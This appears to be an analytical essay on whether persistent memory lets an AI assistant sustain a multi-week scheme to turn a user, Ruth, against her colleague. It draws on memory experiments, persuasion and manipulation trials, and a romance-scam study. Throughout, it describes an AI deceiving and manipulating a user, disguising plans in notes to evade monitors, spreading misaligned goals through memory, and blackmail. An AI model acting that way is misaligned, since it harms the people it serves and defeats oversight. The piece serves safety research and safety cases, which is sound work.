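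Manipulation depends heavily on such subtleties. After five conversations, a human manipulator would sense how far they could take a joke about Tomas. The assistant's note records that Ruth defended him but omits that she was laughing.

One reply, also suggested by the amnesia comparison, is that a model's general sense of how people behave is in its weights, so it survives from one session to the next. The model loses only its sense of Ruth, and some of that comes back with her next message. The store can also hold the old conversations themselves. Three hours of chat is perhaps a few tens of thousands of words, which a current model can reread in full.

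This reply works less well for longer relationships. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, doubts that agents will ever reread their whole history. Doing so at every step would be inefficient, decades of records probably wouldn't fit in a model's context window, and models tend to perform worse with very long inputs. Over years, an assistant would therefore have to rely on summaries or extracts, and the loss of subtlety would matter more than in Ruth's six weeks, when it may not matter much.

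### Whether a new session would adopt the goal

A note is only text. When the sixth conversation begins, the model reads "Goal: Ruth stops relying on Tomas" alongside a question about a slide. Developers train models to refuse manipulation, so this one might ignore the goal or even tell Ruth about it.

How serious this is for the scheme depends on where the goal came from. If a hostile operator put it in the system prompt, or if training built it into the weights, every session starts with the goal, and the note only needs to record progress. If the goal arose by accident in one session, later sessions can get it only from the note, and the scheme continues only if a model that wouldn't otherwise have the goal adopts it after reading the note.

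*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a May 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises the possibility that a model reads about a harmful aim in its memory, endorses it, and so chooses not to report it. A note could make this more likely by giving reasons for the aim, for instance that Tomas is bad for Ruth's career. It could also leave out the aim and give only the next step, such as "Ruth would benefit from a private record of Tomas's lapses," which a well-meaning assistant might go along with.

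Experiments can measure how often models take up or drop goals they find in notes. This rate matters. Suppose the assistant ignores the goal in a quarter of its sessions, at random, but does the scheme no other harm. If any eight good sessions are enough, the scheme's chance of success falls from 97% to about 53%. If the assistant instead tells Ruth about the goal, a single such session could end the scheme.

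### Whether someone would find the plan

A plan in a file is easier to find than one hidden in a model's weights, so overseers have a better chance of discovering the plan if the model depends on its notes. DeChant writes that episodic memory, an agent's memory of particular events it took part in, could make agents better at planning and deception but could also help people monitor agents and explain what they did. DeChant thinks people should be able to understand an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and that the agent itself shouldn't be able to edit them.

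Under these rules, Ruth could end the scheme by deleting a single note if the goal existed nowhere else. But several current products break the last rule, because the model writes and rewrites its own notes. Someone also has to read the notes, and who has access to them varies by product.

The model could also disguise the plan in its notes. Redwood Research warns that models may find it easy to pass on goals secretly even in readable text. But an innocent-looking note such as "Ruth hates lateness" contains little of the plan, so the model has to work out more for itself in the next session.

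Even a small risk of discovery adds up over repeated conversations. If each conversation carries a 5% chance that someone finds the plan and stops it, the assistant has only a 54% chance of getting through all twelve undetected. That alone would reduce the 97% figure to about 52%.

### Whether the model needs a written plan at all

A harder objection to answer is that written plans may make no difference. Suppose the assistant's memory holds only innocent facts, such as that Ruth hates lateness and that Tomas missed a deadline. A model clever enough to turn Ruth against Tomas could work out how from these facts in every session, so it wouldn't need a written plan.

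A less capable model would need a note but might follow it badly. Suppose its note is "bring up the missed deadline again", and Ruth has just mentioned that Tomas spent that week in hospital with his son. A model that understood the plan would drop the subject, but one that didn't might raise the deadline anyway and make Ruth feel sorry for Tomas.

A clever model still needs persistent memory to supply the facts, but it leaves nothing suspicious for the developer or anyone else to find. It may not need a plan until the end. Dassanayake and colleagues imagine an AI system that gains an employee's trust over many interactions, learns something compromising, and then uses it for blackmail. An accurate record of those interactions would be enough for the blackmail, even if the model first thought of it on the last day.

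The objection is stronger for the less clever model, but it doesn't cover models in between. Following a plan is often easier than inventing one, so a model might devise a good plan in only one of twenty attempts and still follow it competently. A written plan also keeps its sessions consistent. Without one, the assistant might praise Tomas on Monday and attack him on Thursday because each seemed sensible at the time. Notes therefore help most if the model can understand and adapt a good plan but can't reliably come up with the same one twice.

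### Otto's notebook

Suppose the assistant can follow a six-week plan, but only with its notes. It isn't obvious whether the model itself then has the ability to follow such a plan. Philosophers have long disagreed about a similar case of a man with a notebook.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere, then walks there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook serves as his memory. On this view, Otto and his notebook form a single thinking system.

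Clark and Chalmers count what is written in Otto's notebook among his beliefs, but they don't say the same of everything a person might read. The notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily look things up in it, and automatically accepts what he finds. He also consciously accepted each entry at some point in the past, though they are unsure whether this condition is necessary.

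An assistant's notes could easily meet the conditions on use and access, since software can load them at the start of every session. Automatic acceptance is less certain, because a model might refuse to pursue a goal in its notes. A note planted by an outsider would fail the condition on past acceptance, but the assistant might act on it anyway.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa, two leading critics, accuse Clark of sliding from the claim that an object is closely connected to a thinker to the claim that it is part of the thinker's mind. The paper opens with a joke about this mistake, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. The nerves that make a muscle contract aren't part of the muscle, and in the same way a notebook isn't part of Otto's memory just because he relies on it. Adams and Aizawa think what matters is how a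 process works internally. For example, words in a notebook have meaning only by social convention, whereas Adams and Aizawa hold that thoughts don't get their meaning that way. They would presumably regard the assistant's notes as a tool that the model uses.

In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark had already said that a notebook can't think on its own, and pointed out that a single neuron can't either. He cares about how the stored information guides Otto's reasoning and behaviour. Adams and Aizawa replied that the essay doesn't answer their charge of confusing a close connection to the mind with being part of it. Piredda (2017) later defended the extended mind against them in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*.

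A developer can write a safety case without settling whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Both sides agree that Otto reaches the museum and that he might not have done so without the notebook. If Adams and Aizawa are right, the model might be unable to sustain a six-week plan, but the assistant could still turn Ruth against Tomas. A safety case is about the deployed system, so an inability claim in it has to cover the model together with its stored notes and the software that writes and retrieves them.

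Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but has mistakenly written 51st Street in his notebook, so he walks there instead. Two copies of an assistant with identical weights could likewise treat Ruth differently because of one line in a file. Testing a copy with an empty memory wouldn't reveal what a copy with that line would do.

Clark also discusses the philosopher Kim Sterelny's objection that notebooks are in a shared space where other people can interfere with them. For an assistant, this is a danger because an outsider might plant a note, but also a safeguard because Ruth or the developer might delete one. A safety case therefore also has to cover who can read and change the notes.

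### Notes that change the aim

The argument about notes usually concerns a model that already has a harmful aim, but Herd and Redwood Research consider whether memory could give a model such an aim.

Herd argues that memory can change a model's alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intended). A new belief can change how a model applies its values without changing the values themselves. Herd imagines an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. If it stores the conclusion that some animals or AI systems count as people, it will apply the same values very differently. Similarly, an assistant trained to look after Ruth's interests might store the belief that Tomas is holding her back, and come to see undermining him as a kindness to her.

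The evidence for this was thin. Herd mentioned reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, perhaps partly because of ChatGPT's memory feature, but hadn't studied the reports closely. In April 2025, Herd also thought agents weren't yet competent enough to manage their own memories, and knew of none that did so in the way the post describes. Products such as Anthropic's memory tool now let agents decide what to write down, which makes this obstacle smaller.

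Redwood Research describes how a rare aim could spread through notes. Suppose a model usually behaves well but occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. Most of the time it does nothing significant about the objection, but once in a while it writes a note encouraging later sessions to act. If enough later sessions write similar notes, the objection could grow into a lasting goal for which the model would deceive its developer.

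Aims of gaining long-term influence might be especially likely to spread, because they give the model a reason to influence its later sessions. Tests before release could easily miss this spread, since it depends on a long series of notes that testers would struggle to reproduce.

Redwood Research is mainly concerned with memory that many sessions share across different tasks. If an assistant has a separate memory for each user, an aim that arises in one user's conversations can't spread to other users through memory, but it could still affect that user.

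The proposed countermeasures include keeping memories readable, deleting them from time to time, and having a second copy of the model monitor the first without access to its memories. The second copy wouldn't have read whatever persuaded the first, but it would also lack context. If it saw only the tenth conversation, the suggestion that Ruth keep a record of Tomas's lapses might look like ordinary workplace advice.

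Redwood Research called the risk "currently speculative" because there were no clear examples and it wasn't clear what kind of memory would carry the values. The kind of memory is less uncertain now that most memory products store ordinary text. People should also find it easier to notice a spreading aim in ordinary text than in Redwood Research's example, where the model writes its notes in a form that people can't read.

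## Experiments on agents that work from notes

The odds for Ruth's assistant came from guesses about how reliable a model is within a session and how often a handoff works. Researchers have measured similar quantities, though mostly in agents that write software or play video games. The cleanest experiment would give one model the same long task with and without notes. Many experiments also change something else, usually the model, which makes the effect of the notes harder to isolate.

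### Tasks that take a working week

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) attributes the wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, to the model having solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May 2026, METR added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. METR also estimated most of the human completion times for its longest tasks. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people who had done them.

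METR has since added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

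A working week is far longer than the roughly six hours of human work in the scheme against Ruth. If a 40-hour time horizon applied to manipulation, the half-life rule would give the assistant a 90% chance of completing the scheme in one sitting, so the length of the job would not be much of an obstacle. But the 40-hour figure comes from software tasks and may not apply to manipulation.

METR itself gives several reasons for doubt. It expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks are all scored automatically, none involves dealing with another agent, few require careful use of a limited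 resource, and very few punish mistakes. The scheme against Ruth differs in all four respects. The assistant has no automatic check of how much she trusts it, she reacts to what it does, her patience is limited, and a lie she catches may end the scheme.

METR's tasks also don't require the agent to hide what it is doing or to wait. A software agent has no reason to conceal that it is fixing a bug. It usually works several times faster than a person, so even a task that would take a person a week doesn't involve weeks in which the world changes while the model isn't running.

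In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that usage data from OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in ordinary company work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. If that is true of programming inside an AI company, the gap could be even wider for office friendships.

The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Manipulation probably has more in common with these tasks than with debugging, though neither task is much like reading Ruth's mood.

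METR's definition of a task helps decide whether twelve short chats count as one long task or twelve short ones. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The scheme against Ruth is closer to debugging, because nobody could run the eighth conversation well without knowing about the first seven, and the notes have to supply that knowledge.

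Time horizons can't measure how well notes supply long-horizon coherence, because each figure covers a model together with the software around it. Measuring what notes add requires experiments on memory.

### 413 files and one badge

*Pokémon Red* is a video game from the 1990s in which the player travels between towns and caves and collects badges by beating gym leaders. It has become a popular test for agents because a playthrough takes a model tens of thousands of steps, far too many to fit in a context window. The model therefore needs written notes to keep track of what it tried days earlier.

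On 6 November 2026, Anthropic published a report on agent memory that compared two of its models at this game. The most detailed account of the comparison is Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026). Each model had a folder in which it could write anything. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, wrote down almost everything, often with a separate file for each battle, object and character. After about ten thousand steps, it had earned one badge and had nearly a million characters of notes in 413 files across 225 folders. The notes went out of date as the game progressed, and the model spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it created and deleted files for 17 steps in a row without making a move.

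Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files over the same number of steps and won four badges. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) gives nine files, but the other accounts agree on ten. Anthropic attributed the model's advantage to writing down only what the game didn't display. The model could read its money and position off the screen at any time, but without notes it would have lost the strategies it had tried and the rules it had set itself.

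The comparison suggests that giving a model somewhere to write isn't enough, and that newer models make better use of the same folder. It doesn't show that short notes work better than long ones or that notes quadruple the number of badges, because both models had notes, Fable 5 is much better in many other ways, and there was only one run of each, as Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*. A developer who found in 2025 that a memory tool hardly helped its model would have been unwise to assume the same of the next one.

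Notes can also fail to help when a model does not recognise what it needs to write down. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), a longer record of Claude playing the game by Julian Bradshaw and a friend who had followed the attempts, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had spent weeks and about 50,000 steps searching one office building for a key. The key was on the floor, but the model treated things on the floor as worthless, so it never recognised the key as something to record.

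The same model then crossed a large park in 8,000 steps by searching methodically and keeping track in its notes. Much later, when it needed an item it had left there, it went back and used its notes to find it quickly. It then spent 112,000 steps in an abandoned mansion, misjudging which switches opened which barriers and writing those misjudgments in its notes.

Opus 4.6 got stuck near the end of the game in a cave with boulder puzzles, because it didn't recognise the switches the boulders had to go on. A viewer who commented on Bradshaw's post said the model had once written a note describing a switch, which helped with later puzzles until the model deleted it while clearing out its notes. Opus 4.7 could see the switches. Another viewer reported that it also wrote good notes on the solutions and used them to solve the same puzzles again several times.

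Claude kept pursuing the goal of finishing the game for months, using notes that ranged from excellent to ruinous. The longest delays came from failures of vision or reasoning, which bear on the second premise of the notes argument, that the model can do its part in each session. It is hard to say how much the notes contributed to the final success, because the developer had also changed the software, letting Opus 4.7 save screenshots and press more buttons in one step. Nobody has run the older models on the new version.

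The models had also read walkthroughs of the game during training. They knew roughly where to go next, so the notes only had to record their progress. An assistant trying to turn Ruth against Tomas would have read plenty about office quarrels, but no step-by-step guide to influencing Ruth in particular.

### One wrong note at Mt. Moon

Anthropic's November report also described an experiment that comes much closer to isolating the effect of a note. In the game, the player has to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from west to east. Claude used a building near the western entrance as a landmark but recorded it as being on the eastern side, so each time it left the building, it treated the cave as already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town, and never reached the city beyond the cave.

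Anthropic then ran dreaming, a review that a model carries out between sessions, on the same folder of notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced dreaming to developers in May as a research preview. The model compared its notes with the word-for-word log of the session, noticed the error and corrected it. Qubit reports that Claude then went straight back into the cave with the corrected note and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

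This is a single pair of runs, but both used the same model and game, and the main difference was the correction to the notes. The case supports the concern that one corrupted note can spoil every later session. It also shows that a model can repair such a note if it has an accurate record to check against.

Ruth's assistant might have such a record too, since many products keep old conversations. A transcript would show what she said about Tomas, but not always whether she was angry or joking. The Pokémon log could settle where a building stood, but Ruth's assistant has no equivalent record of her feelings.

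A review between sessions could also work against a manipulator. The developer can choose to approve changes to memory before they take effect, and a reviewer might then see "Next: suggest that Tomas is undermining her". If the changes take effect automatically, the review might instead make the plan tidier and easier to follow. The Mt. Moon experiment involved nothing that a reviewer would want to remove, so it doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

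### Scores with and without notes

In two other tests in the report, Anthropic gave Claude a large collection of documents and let it build a wiki. One collection held about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Claude built and refined its wiki over 128 sessions, and its score on a 25-question test rose from 13% to 48%, according to Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026).

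The other collection was about company mergers, and its questions required connecting several sources. Claude answered 87% of them correctly with its wiki and 73% when it searched the documents directly. This comparison is more informative because the information was available in both conditions. Working through the documents beforehand and keeping notes cut the errors by about half.

The way Claude built the Stainless wiki may matter more to the notes argument than the scores do. The project had 128 sessions and so 127 handoffs, compared with eleven in the scheme against Ruth, and it still produced a useful wiki. But mistakes are easier to recover from in a wiki than in manipulation, because a later session can fix bad pages and there is no target who might become suspicious in the meantime. In the earlier arithmetic, this corresponds to the case where any eight good sessions out of twelve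 are enough.

Anthropic also used an existing test, Continual Learning Bench, to see whether models get better at a series of related tasks as they gain experience. Results improved with each generation, according to A1.ro's *Anthropic dezvăluie că inteligența artificială Claude poate „visa”*. Sonnet 4.6 got as far as writing down hypotheses, Opus 4.7 began to combine what it had learned into reference documents, and Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle of learning from experience.

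When Anthropic then instructed the models to record only failures, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost much of the advantage that memory had given them, while Sonnet 4.6 lost less. Because the experiment changed the notes while keeping each model the same, it suggests that the stronger models benefited a good deal from choosing what to record. The result may also apply to disguised notes, since an assistant that can store only facts that would look innocent to Ruth is restricted too. One can only guess whether it would lose as much.

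Notes aren't always better than keeping the old text. On the public leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which covers 301 tasks in six sequences, the top system is Sonnet 4.6 with its earlier work left in the context window. Its average reward is 0.196. The same model inside Claude Code, which can keep files, scores 0.185, and the average gain from experience is 0.241 for both. If a task is short enough to reread, like the twelve conversations with Ruth, a model may not need to write good notes, except perhaps to record an aim it never stated.

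### When the user has changed since last week

Unlike wikis and caves, people change between sessions. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an assistant copes with this while helping a simulated user with jobs such as reservations and orders. Each of the 161 tasks depends on earlier sessions, in which the user may have changed their mind, contradicted themselves or left something unfinished. The software stores a summary of every session and retrieves the relevant ones. To pass, the assistant has to call the right tools in the right order, leave the database in the correct state and give the user a satisfactory answer. *MOMENTO* is one of dozens of tests for agent memory. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 82 benchmark records for agents that handle images, sound or video.

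Merin and colleagues ran each task three times with five models.

| Model | Passed at least once in three tries | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 78% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | 45% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75% | 42% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B-IT | 74% | 39% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68% | 33% |

These are small or mid-sized models, and the strongest current ones would probably do better. The reported percentages imply that the best model passed 77 tasks in all three runs, failed 35 in all three and had mixed results on 49. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, a model that passed 78% of tasks at least once would have passed only about 6% of all tasks three times, but this one passed 48%. METR found a similar split for GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its time horizon and always failed on another third. Both results support the earlier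 doubt about how much spare sessions would help a manipulator.

The models usually failed because they skipped a check. They had information about a tool for looking up, say, a user's membership benefits, but relied on what they had seen in an earlier session instead of calling it. Merin and colleagues conclude that the models treated old history as a guide to the present when they should have confirmed that it was still true. The notes were available to retrieve, and the errors occurred when the models acted on them.

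Ruth's assistant could easily make this mistake if she and Tomas made up between sessions. A booking agent can look up the user's membership status, but the manipulator can only ask Ruth how she and Tomas are getting along, and asking too often would seem odd. She talks about her work without much prompting, though, so an attentive model would have plenty of chances to notice that its notes are stale. MOMENTO can't show how a real person would behave here, because another language model played the user.

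### Whether a new session takes up the old goal

A note might pass on every fact without conveying the goal. The next session has to work out its task from text, so a handoff is an obvious place for goal drift, which is what researchers call a gradual departure from an assigned goal.

In late 2025, Anthropic asked a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to build a large web application from a one-line request, over many context windows. Recently Heard's *Anthropic Says It Solved The Long-running AI Agent Problem* describes two ways this went wrong. Sometimes the agent attempted too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that much of the application already worked, and declare the job finished.

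Deciding too early that a task is finished is a mild form of goal drift. Notes can prevent this, but they can also cause it, because an agent may mistake a record of progress for a record of completion. In the seventh session, Ruth's assistant might read that she had complained about Tomas twice without prompting, conclude that the work was done, and go back to helping with slides.

Anthropic's remedy was much like the routine it recommends with its memory tool, in which each session updates a progress log. Anthropic also gave the agent testing tools to find bugs that weren't obvious from the code. The account gives no success rates with and without the log, and the demonstration covered only web applications. In that demonstration, a good handoff needed an explicit list of what remained and a way to check what was finished. The assistant could write the list, but it is much less clear how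 it would test whether "make Ruth doubt Tomas" was complete.

Opus 4.7's game of Pokémon shows drift at a smaller scale. When the model got stuck in a cave, it tended to leave and do something else, sometimes abandoning a puzzle it could have solved. It wasted a lot of steps but came back and won. It didn't lose sight of the goal, but much of the reminder was in the game itself, since a model that starts a session in the middle of *Pokémon Red* hardly needs a note to work out that it should try to win. If a session instead started with Ruth's question about a slide, the model would have no such hint that it was supposed to be undermining her colleague.

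Models can follow a stored instruction long after the person who wrote it has forgotten it. Illingworth told an AI tool to bring back only peer-reviewed research, then forgot about the instruction. It stayed in the tool's memory file, and for months the tool left out the preprints and company papers where much of the useful work was appearing. No error message appeared, and Illingworth noticed only because colleagues kept sending papers that the tool should have found. This is one person's experience, and it is the easiest case for a model to go along with, because the aim was harmless and came from the user.

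Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. The released version refused. Anthropic judged a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, to be well below the capability needed. This is somewhat reassuring, and more relevant than a score at Pokémon. But an influence campaign usually means reaching a large audience, which takes more organisation than twelve chats with one person who has come for advice, so a model could fail at the campaign and still manage the chats. The refusals were also to openly harmful tasks, whereas a note can leave out the harmful aim.

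An experiment could test whether agents adopt goals they find in their notes. Some agents would get a goal in the system prompt, where it appears as an instruction in every session, and others would get the same goal only as a note from an earlier session. Researchers would then count the sessions in which the agent pursued, ignored or reported the goal. The goal could be harmless, such as steering a volunteer towards one of two equally good holiday destinations. A third group with no notes would show how much the notes added.

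### Scores, rematches and open notebooks

Notes work well in games and software projects because the agent soon finds out whether a note was right. If it was wrong, the agent falls off the ledge in Pokémon or fails a test in a coding project. Anthropic also tests models on Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs benchmark in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and the bank balance shows how the business is doing. The assistant has no comparable measure of Ruth's trust. She may say "good point" because she agrees or because she is late for a meeting, but the assistant would record a success either way, and the next session would build on it.

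The model would still get clear feedback if Ruth dropped Tomas from the presentation or told it to leave him alone, but either would come late. Until then, it has to rely on its interpretation of her replies, and its notes can be no more accurate than that interpretation.

Mistakes are also easier to recover from in games. Towards the end of *Pokémon Red*, Opus 4.7 lost a close match with its final opponent. It remembered to buy healing items, returned and won, according to a comment on Bradshaw's post. An assistant that Ruth has caught lying about missed deadlines can't try again on the same terms, and a careful note about what went wrong would be of little use if she had stopped confiding in it.

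Fable 5 did well with notes on the strategies it had tried and the rules it had set itself, but notes of that kind would give a manipulator away if Ruth could read them. Notes on who she works with and what annoys her would look innocent. They correspond to the facts Fable 5 didn't bother to record because they were on the screen. A conversation has no screen displaying such facts, so notes on them are much more useful to the assistant than they would be in a game.

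## Trials of influence on people over repeated conversations

Good notes are useful to a manipulator only if they help change somebody's mind. Experiments with video games and wikis can't test that, so the evidence has to come from trials in which people talk to a model and researchers measure what those people believe or do afterwards.

Suppose Ruth distrusts Tomas more after twelve conversations with the assistant than she would have after one. The cause could be exposure, because she has heard more of the assistant's arguments and has got used to trusting it. It could be knowledge, because the assistant has learned what she cares about and who she works with. Or it could be strategy, if the assistant used the early conversations to make the later ones work better. Even an assistant with no memory benefits from exposure, and an honest assistant with memory gains knowledge. Only a gain from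 strategy would support the notes argument, but most trials that last days or weeks measure a mixture of the three.

### What one conversation can do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested persuasion in single conversations on 76,977 UK adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models that was trying to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the two most persuasive models, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

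Later experiments followed people for longer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

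Fading matters less when an assistant talks to Ruth twice a week. If an effect shrinks at a steady rate to 40% after a month, about 90% of it is left after three or four days. People may forget fastest at first, in which case less would be left. But these trials don't show how much a second or a twelfth conversation would add to the effect of the first.

A single conversation can also change moral judgments and actions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a trial with about fifty people, the effect on moral judgments was still there two weeks later. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations averaging seven minutes had sizeable effects on political behaviour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also had AI and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The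 AI raised about 15 pence more per person, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation specifically, rather than persuasion in general. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which uses such tests to judge models against its manipulation threshold. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who had to form a view on a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third of participants read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges. For half of the people who talked to Gemini, the researchers gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. For the other half, they told it to pursue the goal with manipulative tactics, such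 as appeals to fear or guilt.

The table gives the share of people who changed sides, among those who started out against the side that the cards or Gemini favoured.

| Topic | Read cards | Talked to Gemini, which had only a goal | Talked to Gemini, which had instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

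Gemini did much better than the cards on investments and public policy, but on supplements it beat them only when it was told to manipulate people. Those instructions made little difference on the other two topics. In the policy conversations, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies with the instructions and 9% without them, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with smaller changes of opinion. People's actions changed less than their opinions. For example, the share who gave up part of their bonus for a political cause rose from 12% to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance.

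The funds were fictional, so participants had no experience of them to weigh against Gemini's claims. Ruth, by contrast, has worked with Tomas and has her own opinion of him. King (2026) also warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in this controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Each participant had only one session with Gemini, so it had no notes about them.

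### What a profile of the person adds

In their 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added only 0.43 points to a model's persuasiveness on average, and never more than one point. A large effect would have suggested that Ruth's assistant should do better in the twelfth conversation than in the first, even without a strategy. The researchers tried three methods. The simplest put the person's first rating, and their explanation of it, into the model's prompt. Another trained the model on conversations labelled with people's views and nine personal details, such as age and party. The third used the same information to train a second model, which picked the most persuasive of several possible replies.

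Even if Ruth's assistant gained 0.43 points in each of twelve conversations and none of it faded, the total would be only about five points, which counts against the value of a stored profile. But Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages written to suit a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the findings may conflict partly because the two groups define personalisation differently.

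I'd expect notes to matter more for Ruth than for a voter, however, because they contain more than a profile of her.

In a political argument, the model has information about the subject from its training and lacks only information about the listener. Ruth's conversations are about Tomas, and the assistant's only information about him comes from what she has told it.

This matters because most of AI's persuasive effect seems to come from the information it gives people. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims per AI conversation. When they limited the AI to the message length and writing speed of a human, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Without memory, Ruth's assistant could discuss only what she complained about that day, but with notes it could bring up the curt email and the missed deadline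 together. The trials of personalisation didn't test this kind of knowledge.

The assistant could also make things up. Participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell accurate claims about public policy from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive. But Ruth was there when Tomas missed his deadline, so she is more likely to notice that the other two never happened.

### A week on WhatsApp

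Romance-baiting is a fraud in which criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. It has a fixed goal, takes many sessions and depends on remembering what the victim has said, so it closely resembles the schemes in the notes argument. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from these operations, many of them survivors of human trafficking, and then ran a harmless imitation of the fraud.

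Researchers recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. The volunteers believed that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent. Both partners followed a seven-day agenda drawn from scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers in the final analysis, 46% installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's. The volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the AI.

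The agent held its conversations through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon on METR's tasks was only about an hour. Yet the agent kept up a false identity for a week and worked towards a request on the last day. Each morning, software gave it a new prompt containing its backstory, its objectives, the day's agenda, a summary of every earlier day and the last 20 messages. The software also prompted it to restart the conversation after a long silence.

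This is good evidence that a model with a short time horizon can keep up a deception for a week if it has the right notes. But people wrote the agenda and gave it to the agent as an instruction, so the trial doesn't show whether a model could devise such an agenda or would adopt one it found in its own notes. The trial also didn't test an agent without the summaries or one without the agenda, so it can't show how much either contributed. Exposure may also explain some of the AI's lead, since volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

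The sample was also very small. If the percentages mean that ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's, an exact test for paired results would give a p-value below 0.05 only if all four also installed the AI's app. The two apps were different, and ten of the 32 volunteers who enrolled dropped out. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of practice.

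The interviews are arguably more relevant to the notes argument than the trial. In one operation in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked from scripts to make first contact and build trust, and several might share one victim. Once the victim trusted them, they handed the case to a senior specialist who took the money. Human manipulators can therefore run a long scheme without any one person keeping track of all of it. Workers now also paste victims' messages into ChatGPT to get replies that fit the conversation.

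The managers kept the last stage for their most skilled people, though, instead of relying on scripts. That stage requires improvisation and close attention to the victim's emotions, and notes help little with either.

### Memory switched on and off

Researchers can separate the effect of memory from that of exposure by giving everyone the same number of conversations and randomly choosing whose assistant remembers the earlier ones. At least two trials have done this.

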